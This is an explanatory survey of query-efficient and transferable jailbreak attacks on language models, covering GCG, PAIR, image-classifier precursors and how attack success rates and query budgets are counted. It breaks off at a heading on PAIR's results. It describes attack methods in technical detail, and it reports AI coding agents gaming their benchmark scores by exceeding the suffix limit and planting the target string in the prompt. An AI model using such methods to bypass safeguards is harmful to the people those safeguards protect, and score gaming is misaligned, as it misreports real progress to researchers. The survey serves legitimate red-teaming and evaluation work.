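# Query-efficient and transferable adversarial attacks on large language models, and defences against them

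## What a black-box attack is and how its cost is counted

A large language model typically writes by predicting one token (a word or a piece of one) after another. Its developers turn it into a chat assistant by training it further on examples of good answers and on people's preferences between answers. Part of that training teaches it to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for help with fraud. A jailbreak is a prompt that makes the model produce what it had learned to refuse. In a black-box attack, the attacker looks for such a prompt from outside, by sending text to the deployed model and reading the replies. The target is the model under attack together with any filters around it. A query is one prompt sent to the target and the reply it returns.

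Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, put the attacker's task formally. Given a harmful goal G, find a prompt P such that

JUDGE(LLM(P), G) = True,

where LLM(P) is the target's reply and JUDGE is a function that decides whether the reply fulfils the goal. P may be any sequence of tokens, of any length. The definition sets no limit on how many prompts the attacker may try, so two attacks can both solve the problem at very different prices.

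Developers attack their own models to find and repair weaknesses before release, a practice called red teaming. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) observed that companies relied on people to do this by hand, and that people cannot cover the range of things users might type. This is the main argument for automating the job. Outside evaluators also red-team models, including the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which runs tests with the leading companies. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 recorded a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests, for every system the institute had tested.

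### What the attacker can see

An attacker's search method depends on what the target returns. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access, and deployed products add a fourth.

An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute gradients. They can use a single gradient to estimate, for every position in the prompt, which replacement tokens would make the reply more likely to start with chosen words, such as an agreement to help. The attacker still has to test these replacements, because tokens are discrete and the estimate is rough, but gradients guide the search from the first step.

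An attacker without access to the model's weights may still see the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible next tokens. The attacker then cannot calculate in which direction to change the prompt, but can measure whether a change helped. If changing one word raises the probability of the attacker's chosen opening for the reply from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the change helped, even though the visible reply is still the same refusal. For classifiers, the US standards agency NIST (2025) calls attacks that use such scores score-based, and attacks that use only the final answer decision-based.

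Most users of a chat product see only the text of its replies. A flat refusal gives an attacker almost no information, so the attacker usually has a second model grade how close each reply came to complying. These grades can only be as informative as the replies themselves. In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that chooses its next strategy based on the target's last response. It succeeded on 92% of requests against a small Llama 3.1 model, but on only 38.5% and 16% against OpenAI's two open-weight gpt-oss models. They suggest that the gpt-oss models' very uniform refusals gave the attack little information for choosing its next strategy.

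In the fourth case, the attacker receives text that has passed through a filter. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) includes targets where a separate detector reads both prompt and response and replaces anything harmful with a fixed refusal. An attacker who receives that refusal may not know whether the model declined or whether it complied and the detector replaced its response. Having the model's weights would not resolve this either, because the model's gradients do not describe the detector.

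Papers define "black-box" differently. Nasr and colleagues count access to token probabilities as black-box, while Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, reserve the term for attackers who see only text. NIST adds a grey-box category for partial knowledge, such as knowing a model's architecture but not its parameters. Two attacks described as "black-box" may therefore get very different amounts of information from each query.

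### Queries, computation and people

An attack can spend three things, and papers often report one as if it were the total.

Of the resources a black-box attack uses, queries to the target are the one a defender can observe. He et al. compare attacks mainly by the number of queries because every black-box attack has to send them, anyone can count them, and providers limit them. Commercial services impose rate limits, and a run of suspicious prompts can lead to a warning or a closed account. Their protocol counts every reply the target generates, so a single request that returns several replies counts as several queries.

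Computation on the attacker's side is a separate bill. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measure it in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the elementary arithmetic steps of a neural network. Running a model with N parameters over L tokens costs about 2NL of them. For a model with 7 billion parameters and a prompt of 100 tokens that makes 1.4 trillion operations, or 1.4 TFLOPs. They then price each kind of attack by the step:

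- An attack from fixed templates pays for one reply from the target and one reading by the judge.
- PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the prompt after each failure, pays for that model as well.
- Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a white-box method that improves a string of tokens added after the request, pays for 128 trial strings and a gradient worth about three more passes. At the sizes above, that is roughly 183 TFLOPs a step before the target has written any reply.

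GCG needed about 400 TFLOPs per request to succeed on half of the test requests against Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. PAIR needed 39 TFLOPs and the templates needed 23.

He and colleagues object to using such a sum as the only measure. Outsiders don't know how many operations a closed model uses for each reply, and two attacks with equal totals can differ greatly in how much they expose the attacker to the target's monitoring. Nasr and colleagues set no limit on the attacker's computation, because they want to know whether a defence works at all, and they think one that can be broken with a day of computation on a cluster of graphics processors does not offer real security. The two groups are answering different questions. Queries are the scarce resource for an attacker whose account may be closed, while computation and labour also matter to a developer deciding whether a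 safeguard would deter a hobbyist.

Labour is the hardest of the three to count. AISI gives one of the few direct measurements, from two systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the first system, using a publicly known weakness, and more than 7 hours on the second, which required a new attack. Two systems are too few to establish a trend, but measuring only attack success rate would have missed this difference, since both systems were broken.

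Reducing one of the three costs tends to increase another. In the tests by He and colleagues, the attack with the fewest queries, ReNeLLM, averaged 3.9 per request over five targets, but it called its own rewriting model many times before sending anything to the target. Best-of-N, which resends a request with small random changes to the text, used no attacker model and averaged 42.5 queries. CodeAttack, a set of eight hand-written templates, reached 90.7% with at most eight queries and no attacker model, but the results don't count the work of writing the templates.

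Even plain query counts can measure different things in different papers. Chao and colleagues list GCG at 256,000 queries per request, which is its usual 500 steps times 512 trial strings per step. Ehghaghi and colleagues give it a budget of ten because they count steps. In both cases the attacker runs a private copy of the model, where nobody limits or monitors queries, so most of these queries are computation rather than requests to a monitored service.

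### Preparing an attack somewhere else

An attacker without the target's weights can still use gradients by developing the attack on a surrogate, a model whose weights are available. The attack transfers if it also works on the target. Developing it on the surrogate requires no queries to the target, so the target's operator gets no warning.

An attack prepared without querying the target may still need several attempts at the target to succeed. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) optimised suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of open-weight chat models, and then tried them on 388 harmful requests to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which had not been used to prepare them. The requests alone succeeded 1.8% of the time, and adding one suffix optimised on both families raised this to 47.4%. The widely quoted figure of 86.6% comes from allowing up to four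 prompts for each request and counting a success if any of them worked.

Attacks on better-defended models take more attempts and succeed less often. Luo and Han tested transferred GCG suffixes with 15 queries per request. The suffixes succeeded on 99% of requests to GPT-3.5, 15% to GPT-4o and 2% to Claude Sonnet 4. Sending Claude Sonnet 4 the request 15 times without a suffix did slightly better, at 5%.

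Benchmarks have no settled way to count the queries such attacks use. Chao and colleagues leave the query column blank for transferred and hand-written prompts because "it is unclear how to count them". For another attack, they report an average of 2 queries on Vicuna and 25 on Llama 2, Meta's open-weight chat model, and note that these figures omit the queries used earlier to tune the attack's template and starting suffix. The clearest practice would be to report queries during preparation and at delivery separately, and to name the model that received them.

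### What a success rate measures

Somebody or something has to decide whether a reply counts as a success. This is the judge: a person, a rule that looks for refusal phrases, or (now usually) another language model that reads the request and the reply together, and judges of every kind make mistakes. The query budget is the number of queries an attack may send to the target for each test request, meaning each harmful request in the benchmark. With both fixed, the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test requests for which at least one attempt within the budget succeeds. In the notation of He and colleagues, for n requests and a budget of B,

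ASR@B = (1/n) Σᵢ max_b G(xᵢ, yᵢ,b),

where yᵢ,b is the reply to the b-th attempt at request xᵢ and the judge G returns 1 or 0. The maximum means that one success is enough, and that the failures before it leave no trace in the score.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name "attack success rate" (ASR) can mislead, because it suggests the share of attempts that succeed, while the usual figure is the share of requests on which at least one attempt succeeds. Suppose an attacker tries each of ten requests ten times and succeeds once on each. The success rate is 10% per attempt but 100% per request. Published work uses "ASR" for both figures.

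Three sets of test requests recur throughout this literature. AdvBench, released with the 2023 work on transferable suffixes, has 500 harmful strings for a model to reproduce and 500 harmful instructions for it to follow. HarmBench has 510 harmful behaviours, 110 of which involve images. Its first release compared 18 attacks on 33 models and defences. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful behaviours, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic to identify models that refuse too much. It also includes an archive of the prompts that attacks produced.

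### What repetition does to a small chance

Chat models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can fail on Monday and succeed on Tuesday. Let a be the chance that one attempt succeeds. It fails with chance 1 − a. If the attempts are independent, all N of them fail with chance (1 − a)^N, and so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − a)^N.

If a = 0.02, the model resists an average of 98 attempts out of 100. The chance that it resists 100 attempts in a row is 0.98^100, or about 0.13, so the attacker has about a 0.87 chance of succeeding at least once. Thirty-five attempts are enough for better than even odds. Two papers could therefore accurately report success rates of 2% and 87% for the same model and prompt, if one allowed a single attempt and the other allowed 100.

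When the chance of success per attempt, a, is small, the chance that at least one of N independent attempts succeeds depends almost entirely on the product of a and N. A defence that cuts a tenfold, from 0.02 to 0.002, lowers the chance of success within 100 attempts to 0.18, but an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts brings it back to 0.86. The defence therefore helps only a little unless the provider notices the extra 900 prompts.

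Chouldechova and colleagues found that this arithmetic helps explain a published ranking. One study had reported a success rate of 89% on a Llama 2 model for its own method, which varies the settings that control the model's randomness, against 31% for GCG. But it allowed its own method 392 replies per request and GCG only one. With 392 tries, a 0.01 chance of success per try becomes a 0.98 chance of at least one success. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent a set of unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each at a high randomness setting. At least one reply succeeded for 83% of the requests, close to the 88% that an earlier study had reported for the best of 17 jailbreak methods. The two studies used different judges, and many of the requests were hardly harmful to begin with, so the 83% should not be taken as a measure of the model's true weakness, but it is a baseline that a new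 attack should beat.

The query budget can also change which attack ranks higher. He et al. compared Best-of-N with TAP, in which an attacker model grows and prunes a tree of candidate prompts. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP led by 60.5% to 43.5% after 5 queries, but Best-of-N led by 96% to 91.5% after 100.

The formula does not describe attacks that learn from each reply, because their later attempts should be more likely to succeed than their first. It also fails for a model set to answer without randomness, because repeating a prompt produces the same reply. More importantly, a is defined for a single request, so putting an average into the formula overstates the success rate whenever requests differ in difficulty. If half the requests in a benchmark never succeed and half succeed with chance 0.04 per attempt, the average is 0.02. The formula then gives a success rate of 87% after 100 attempts,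 but the actual rate is 49%.

Requests differ a great deal in how hard they are. Luo and Han sent 100 plain harmful requests to several models under four query budgets. The table compares their measurements for two of the models with what the formula would predict from the five-query result if every request were equally hard.

| Queries per request | 5 | 15 | 36 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, measured | 58% | 83% | 94% | 98% |
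| Vicuna, predicted | – | 93% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, measured | 5% | 5% | 6% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, predicted | – | 14% | 31% | 56% |

A forecast based on five requests out of a hundred is imprecise, but that can't explain a gap as wide as the one between 56% and 9%. Claude Sonnet 4's chance of complying with the plain wording must have been close to zero for most of these requests, so repetition alone did little to help. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, therefore give each request its own chance of success and model the spread of those chances with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. How fast an attack gains from extra queries then depends on how many requests have a chance near zero, which can't be determined from the average success rate on a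 single attempt.

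## From image classifiers to transferable suffixes, 2013 to 2023

Before chatbots existed, researchers had worked out how to learn more from each reply and how to prepare attacks on a surrogate. They developed both techniques on image classifiers, which are neural networks that take a picture and return a label such as "tiger cat", sometimes with a confidence score for every possible label. A query consists of one image and the classifier's output. The attacker tries to change the label by altering the pixels so slightly that a person would see no difference. The altered picture is called an adversarial example.

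### Examples that fool more than one network

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change that works. For an image x and a wrong label l, their problem was

minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l,

where f is the classifier, r is the change to the pixels and ‖r‖ is its size. They looked for approximate solutions with a standard optimiser, and found one for every image they tried.

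The researchers tested whether these changes were accidents of a single training run by feeding examples made for one network to others. On handwritten digits, examples made for a network with two hidden layers of 200 units caused errors 20.3% of the time in a similar network with layers of 100 units. The rate was only 6.6% in the opposite direction. Larger random noise caused no errors in either network, so the examples were exploiting something the two had in common. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) later reported transfer rates from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the two models and the data.

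How often an adversarial example transfers to another network depends heavily on the attacker's goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives the label the attacker chose. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compared the two on 100 photographs and five large networks. Between 61% and 95% of the untargeted examples made on one network also fooled another. Targeted examples produced the chosen label on another network at most 4% of the time, and making larger changes to the images did not raise that rate.

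To see why, they plotted the labels that each network gave as they moved away from one photograph in two directions. The region with the correct label had nearly the same outline in all five networks, so a change that moved the image out of that region in one network usually did so in the others. Further out, the networks disagreed about the label. Each plane they plotted contained at most 21 of the 1,000 possible labels, so a search confined to one plane could not reach most target labels.

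To address this, they optimised one image against four networks at once and then tried it on the fifth. The held-out network returned the chosen label in 11% to 46% of cases, depending on which network it was. They also sent images to Clarifai, a commercial service whose model and training data they did not know. It returned a label close to the chosen one for 18% of the images optimised against four networks, compared with 2% of those optimised against one. Attackers of language models later adopted the use of several surrogates almost unchanged.

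The cause of transfer is less settled. *Explaining and Harnessing* (2014) traced adversarial examples to networks' nearly linear response to their inputs. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of pixels, w·x. An attacker who moves every pixel by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, changes the score by ε Σ|wᵢ|. With enough pixels, the score changes a lot even if ε is tiny, and the same perturbation would work on any model with similar weights. But Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of their large networks were almost perpendicular, which is hard to reconcile with the networks having learned similar weights.

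*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) pointed instead to models' decision boundaries lying close together in all directions, including harmless ones. It also described a specially built set of digits on which adversarial examples failed to transfer between a linear and a quadratic model. Two models can therefore both be accurate at the same task and easy to fool without being fooled by the same examples.

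### Attacks that need only the target's outputs

A surrogate is no use if its examples fail to transfer. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, avoided the problem by estimating the target's own gradient from its confidence scores. They nudged one pixel up and down by a small amount h and measured how the attack's loss f changed:

∂f/∂xᵢ ≈ [f(x + h eᵢ) − f(x − h eᵢ)] / 2h,

where eᵢ stands for a change to pixel i alone.

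Take f(x, y) = x³ + 3y at the point (2, 1), where f is 11, and let h be 0.1. An attacker who can't see the formula asks for four values:

- f(2.1, 1) = 12.261 and f(1.9, 1) = 9.859, which give a slope of 2.402 / 0.2 = 12.01 in x. The true slope is 12.
- f(2, 1.1) = 11.3 and f(2, 0.9) = 10.7, which give a slope of 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 in y, which is exact.

Subtracting 0.01 times this gradient from the current point gives (1.8799, 0.97), where f is about 9.55. The attacker needed only four queries to find a direction that lowers f, and can now repeat the process from the new point.

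Estimating the gradient takes two queries per pixel value. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values, so one full gradient takes 536,406 queries, and an attack may need hundreds of steps. Chen and colleagues reduced the number of queries by estimating slopes for only 128 values at a time. They also searched for a coarse pattern of 32 by 32 pixels, which they enlarged to cover the image, and concentrated on the areas where earlier changes had been largest.

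Many services return only a label, and almost no small change to the image alters it, so the difference in the formula is nearly always zero. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) therefore introduced the Boundary Attack, which starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong, such as random noise, and gradually moves it towards the original image. Each step moves the image randomly sideways, at a constant distance from the original, then slightly closer, and the attack keeps the result only if the label is still wrong. The attack aims for about half of the sideways moves to keep the wrong label, and takes smaller steps if far fewer do.

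The final changes were about as small as those of the best white-box attacks, but on one standard network the search needed 1.2 million queries on average to converge. DeepFool, a white-box attack, needed 44 passes through the network. An attacker can stop much sooner if the change only has to be hard to see. In one targeted example, after about 10,000 queries, people could see only a cat, but the classifier still labelled the picture a dalmatian.

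The Boundary Attack also exposed a weakness in how researchers had been testing defences. Defensive distillation, a way of retraining a network, had made gradient-based attacks fail by driving the gradients almost to zero. The Boundary Attack, which does not use gradients, still found adversarial examples for distilled networks, and on images of digits it needed changes only slightly larger than on an undefended network.

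### Why tokens are harder than pixels

Neither method carries over directly to text, because both depend on small steps. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter, but a token's number only identifies its entry in a list. Token 501 is not a slightly larger version of token 500, so there is no prompt at x + h eᵢ to send to the model.

An attacker can still swap one token for another and see whether the loss falls, but this reveals little about any other swap. A string of 20 tokens with a vocabulary of 32,000 has about 640,000 possible single swaps. Testing them all takes about as many queries as estimating one full gradient for a large image, but the result is less useful. The image gradient gives a direction in which every pixel can move at once. Token swaps can't be safely combined in this way, because two that each help may be useless together, so the attacker can safely make only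 one swap before measuring again.

### Using what other models have in common

One idea from the image literature, using a surrogate model to choose which queries to send, carried over to language models better than the methods themselves. *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (2019) proposed P-RGF, which estimates the target's gradient by testing random directions biased towards the surrogate's gradient. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, explains that P-RGF first uses some queries to estimate how closely the two gradients match.

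Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of different networks are almost perpendicular, but a surrogate's gradient can still be a much better guide to the target's than a random direction. In a space of 268,203 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between a random direction and the true gradient is typically about 0.002, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means a right angle. A surrogate gradient with a cosine of only 0.05 would be about 26 times better aligned with the target's than a random direction. A surrogate may therefore save many queries even if it is too inaccurate to produce working examples by itself.

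The other idea was to learn a whole distribution of perturbations instead of a single one. Let p_θ be a distribution over changes δ, with adjustable parameters θ, and let L be a loss that the attacker computes from the target's output. To improve the distribution, the attacker draws n changes, tries each of them on the target and estimates

∇_θ E[L(x + δ)] ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ L(x + δᵢ) ∇_θ log p_θ(δᵢ).

The attacker then adjusts θ against this gradient, which makes changes with a low loss more likely. The gradient on the right is taken through the attacker's own distribution, so the attacker needs only the number L from the target. The formula also works when δ cannot change by small amounts, as with strings of text, which is why later attacks could use a language model as the distribution.

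Song, Go and Jung (2026), in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, describe three image attacks of this kind. AdvFlow starts from a pre-trained generative model and adjusts it by querying the target. CGAttack learns a distribution of adversarial changes on surrogates, then keeps some of its parameters fixed and adjusts the rest to the target. MCGAttack trains its generator on many surrogate tasks so that it can adapt to a new target after a few queries. Song and colleagues gave each attack at most 100 queries per image:

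| Attack | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt | Swin | MambaVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvFlow | 18.6% | 5.8% | 4.1% | 3.4% |
| CGAttack | 44.0% | 22.2% | 19.5% | 13.4% |
| MCGAttack | 82.6% | 49.4% | 23.8% | 20.9% |

Attacks that prepared more on surrogates succeeded more often on every target. On ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, MCGAttack's successful attacks averaged only 4.2 queries. Its lead over CGAttack nearly disappeared on Swin, which has a quite different design. Perhaps what it had learned from its surrogates was less relevant there, though the comparison doesn't test this. Song and colleagues were comparing these attacks with their own method, which beat all three.

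### Gradient-guided swaps and universal triggers

An attacker with white-box access can get around part of the problem with tokens. A language model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, before doing anything else with it. The loss does have a gradient with respect to those numbers. HotFlip, which Ebrahimi and colleagues published in 2017, uses that gradient to estimate the effect of a swap without running the model on it. If e_a and e_b are the embeddings of the old and new tokens,

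change in loss ≈ (e_b − e_a) · ∇L.

Suppose each embedding has two numbers, the current word is "good" at (1, 0), and the gradient there is (2, −1). By this estimate, replacing "good" with "fine" at (0.8, 0.5) should change the loss by −0.9, and replacing it with "table" at (−1, 2) should change it by −6. The larger drop for "table" is less reliable because "table" is much further from "good", and a gradient describes the loss accurately only close to the point where it was computed. The estimate is therefore good only for drawing up a shortlist of words to test.

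In 2019 Wallace and colleagues used gradients to find universal triggers, short strings that have the desired effect on many inputs. The attacker adds up the loss over a batch of inputs and looks for one string that lowers the total. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models* (Biswas, Nishino and colleagues, 2025) describes such methods as moving the embedding of each trigger token a little along the gradient, then choosing the real token whose embedding is nearest.

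Until 2023, attempts to use these techniques against chat models mostly failed. Some researchers reported that automatic search could not reliably produce working attacks, and people wrote nearly all successful jailbreaks by hand.

### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). The attack leaves the user's request unchanged and adds a suffix, usually 20 tokens that make no sense to a reader. Three design choices account for most of its success, and all had precedents.

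It starts with the objective. An attacker could try to make the model reproduce one particular harmful answer, but many other answers would serve equally well, and a suffix that produces one exact text is useless for other requests. GCG instead aims for an opening that agrees to help and repeats the request. For a harmless request, this might be "Sure, here is a recipe for bread". If y₁, …, y_H are the tokens of this opening and x is the prompt with its suffix, the loss is

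L(x) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

The loss L falls as the opening becomes more probable. For example, a rise in probability from one in a million to one in ten thousand lowers L from 13.8 to 9.2. The attacker hopes that a model which has begun by agreeing will go on to answer. The opening also repeats the request, because a suffix optimised only to produce "Sure" might succeed by changing the subject. A model asked to forget the question and tell a joke will also say "Sure".

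GCG then searches for a suffix in steps:

1. It computes the gradient of the loss at every position of the suffix, which gives a HotFlip-style estimate for every possible token there.
2. It keeps the 256 most promising tokens for each position.
3. It picks 512 single swaps at random from these lists and runs the model on each of the resulting strings to measure the actual loss.
4. It makes the best of these swaps and starts again, usually for 500 steps.

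With 20 positions, the shortlist contains 5,120 swaps. Each step tests a tenth of them, which is fewer than one in a thousand of the swaps the vocabulary allows. AutoPrompt, an earlier method, worked in almost the same way but chose one position before testing any replacements. This small difference had a large effect. With the same number of trial strings per step, GCG made Llama 2 produce an exact harmful string in 57% of cases and AutoPrompt in 3%. PEZ and GBDA, which optimised continuous stand-ins for tokens, never succeeded.

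To make the suffix universal, GCG sums the losses for several requests and looks for one suffix that lowers the total. It starts with one request and adds the next only when the suffix works on all the earlier ones, which gave better results than using all the requests from the start. To make the suffix transferable, GCG also sums the losses of several surrogate models, much as Liu and colleagues had done with images.

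On Llama 2, a single suffix optimised for 25 requests worked on 84% of 100 new ones, while suffixes optimised separately for individual requests succeeded only 56% of the time. This is surprising, because a suffix made for one request only has to work on that request. Perhaps a search over one request can lower the loss by making one exact opening to the reply more likely without changing how the model treats the request, while a search over 25 requests has to find something more general.

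### How well the suffixes transferred in 2023

The test on GPT-3.5 was part of a larger experiment with five commercial models. The researchers optimised the suffixes for 25 requests on two sizes of Vicuna, with or without two sizes of Guanaco. These were the success rates on other requests:

| Target | Request alone | Better of two suffixes from Vicuna | One suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | Any of four suffixes |
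|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 34.3% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 2.6% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0% | 31.7% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

Nobody had shown such reliable transfer of automatically generated jailbreaks before. Adding Guanaco raised the success rate substantially on Claude 1 but lowered it on GPT-4. The comparison put Google's PaLM 2 at a disadvantage, because the researchers let it produce eight replies to each prompt and counted a success if any of them was harmful. The GPT and Claude models gave one reply, with randomness turned off. PaLM 2's 66% therefore allows up to 32 replies per request.

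The success rates on OpenAI's models may have been high because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's outputs, which made it a better surrogate than most attackers can count on having. GPT-3.5 was also not very robust. One of the researchers took the requests on which the suffixes had failed, spent up to 30 seconds rewording each, and got nearly all of them to work.

As the search went on, the loss on the surrogates kept falling, but success on the commercial models rose for only about the first half of the run, then declined. The later steps seem to have exploited peculiarities of Vicuna and Guanaco. Later tests raised doubts about whether these suffixes transfer to newer models, so the table is best read as a record of 2023 models. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) found that success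 varied with the model, the request and the suffix. Researchers also used the suffixes to train models that generate new ones.

### Faster optimisers

GCG's main expense is running the model on hundreds of strings in order to change one token. Biswas and colleagues returned to continuous stand-ins, the approach that had failed in the comparison with GCG. Their method, exponentiated gradient descent, represents each position in the suffix by a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The model then receives a weighted mixture of embeddings, so the loss has an ordinary gradient and all 20 positions can change at once. If p is the list of probabilities at one position, g the gradient and η the step size, the update is

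new pⱼ = pⱼ exp(−η gⱼ) / Σₖ pₖ exp(−η gₖ).

For example, take three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a gradient of (1, 0, −1) and η = 0.5. The new probabilities are about 0.33, 0.32 and 0.35, so the least likely token has become the most likely. Multiplying by an exponential keeps every probability positive, and dividing by the total makes them add up to 1. An ordinary gradient step could break both rules and would need a separate correction.

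To produce real tokens, the method ends by picking the most probable token at each position. The resulting string can have a much higher loss than the mixture did, so Biswas and colleagues added penalties that push each position towards a single token. They also proved that the basic method converges to a point where the gradient is zero, but the proof assumes a smooth model and does not cover the version used in their experiments, which relies on the Adam optimiser.

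Biswas and colleagues tested 200 requests on each of five open-weight models. The new method had a higher success rate than GCG on all five, including 20.5% to 13.5% on Llama 2 and 60% to 49.5% on Mistral. On Falcon the rates were 50.5% and 47.5%, a difference of six requests that could easily be chance. The clearer gain was in speed, as GCG took far longer to run. These GCG rates are well below those in the original work, but the requests differed and the test was stricter, requiring two automatic judges to agree that a reply was harmful. The new method's suffixes transferred to GPT-3.5 about 20% of the time and had little success on GPT-4o-mini or several Claude models.

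### Optimisers designed by AI agents

By 2026 researchers had published more than 30 such optimisers. In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) gave them to AI coding agents and asked the agents to write better ones. Each agent wrote a new algorithm, ran it with a fixed amount of computation, checked the score and tried again. In the main experiment, the algorithm had to make a small open-weight model output a random string of tokens, and the score was the model's loss on that string. Because a random string is harmless, refusals don't affect the score, which measures only how well the algorithm searches.

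To make the comparison fair, they also tuned the settings of existing methods with Optuna, a standard tool. On random strings held out from the search, tuning lowered the loss of the strongest existing method from 4.02 to 2.45. The best algorithm from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.26, the best from Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 reached 0.24, and the best from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 2.10. The best from GLM 5.1, another Chinese model, reached only 3.64, which is worse than the tuned baseline. Because tuning alone made such a large difference, many published comparisons with untuned methods probably exaggerate how much a new attack adds.

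The new algorithms also worked on tasks the agents had not designed them for. Panfilov and colleagues tried them on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model is processing for someone else. The goal was to make the model output one fixed word instead of following its user's harmless instruction. The best algorithms from Claude and Kimi succeeded in all 50 cases, compared with 82% for the best tuned baseline.

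In a separate experiment, agents worked on jailbreaking GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that checks content against safety rules. In the November 2026 version of the work, Panfilov and colleagues reported that the best new method succeeded up to 80% of the time on requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while existing methods succeeded less than 50% of the time. In an earlier version, they had reported 40% for the best new method and at most 10% for existing methods.

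Most of the progress came from combining and tuning known methods. Claude's best algorithm for random strings merged two variants of a 2024 method and added a gradient-rescaling technique from another paper. The 2024 method, like exponentiated gradient descent, works with continuous stand-ins for tokens. The newest ideas were ways to get a stuck search moving again, such as returning to the best point so far and changing a few tokens at random. Panfilov and colleagues say they saw no fundamentally new kind of algorithm. They regard the results as a lower bound because their set-up let agents test only complete attacks, and agents could not run the smaller experiments that a human researcher would.

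The agents also found ways to improve their scores without improving the attack. After running out of real improvements in the safeguard experiment, Claude lengthened the suffix beyond the limit and started new runs from the best earlier suffix. This greatly improved its score on the training strings but not on held-out ones. Within eight attempts, GPT-5.5 found that it could put the random string into the prompt at the start, which made the string much easier to elicit. Panfilov and colleagues excluded that version from their main comparison, and it did worse than the tuned baseline on Meta-SecAlign.

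All these algorithms need the target's weights. Panfilov and colleagues say their methods transfer in the sense that the same algorithm works well when rerun on another model with that model's gradients, not that a string made on one model works on another. An attacker facing a closed model could run a better optimiser on a surrogate, but a lower loss on the surrogate may not help, because GCG's transfer rates fell in the second half of its run while its loss was still improving.

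## Language models as attackers: jailbreaks in tens of queries, 2023 to 2026

GCG tests hundreds of thousands of trial strings and needs access to the model's weights. People who wrote jailbreaks by hand tried a few sentences, read the refusal and rephrased, all without access to the weights. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, October 2023) used a second language model, the attacker model, to automate this process. The method, Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), needs only the text of the target's replies.

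### How PAIR works

The attacker model starts with the test request, a general strategy of persuasion and a few examples. It then repeats four steps:

1. The attacker model writes a candidate prompt.
2. The target replies. It sees only this prompt and none of the earlier attempts.
3. A judge reads the prompt and the reply and decides whether the attempt succeeded.
4. If it failed, PAIR adds the prompt, the reply and the verdict to the attacker model's chat history. The attacker model writes a short assessment of what to change, and then a new prompt.

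A harmless example is an attack on a paint shop's chatbot that has been instructed never to name a colour. The attacker model has to make it name the colour of a clear sky. Its first prompt is the direct question, which the bot declines to answer. The second requests a short poem about a summer noon, and the bot compares the sky to the sea without naming a colour. This reply shows that the bot will talk about the sky, so the third prompt requests the answer key to a children's weather quiz. The key contains the word "blue", and the attack stops after three queries. Three steps of GCG would have changed at most three tokens, whereas each new PAIR prompt can take a completely different approach.

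PAIR runs many such conversations in parallel. With N conversations of at most K rounds each, it sends at most N × K queries. Chao and colleagues used 30 conversations of three rounds, or at most 90 queries. They preferred many short conversations because most successes came in the first or second round and each further round added fewer. In conversations of more than 50 rounds, the attacker model got stuck in a loop and the success rate fell.

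The success rate also depended on the attacker model. Against Vicuna, the open-weight model Mixtral succeeded on 88% of requests, a smaller Vicuna model on 78% and GPT-3.5 on 69%. Chao and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5's safety training made it a worse attacker, and that open-weight models were easier to hold to the required output format. In another experiment, the attack succeeded on 93% of requests with the written assessment and 87% without it. That difference may be noise, since the same unmodified attack scored 88% in the main experiment.

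### PAIR's results on the models of 2023

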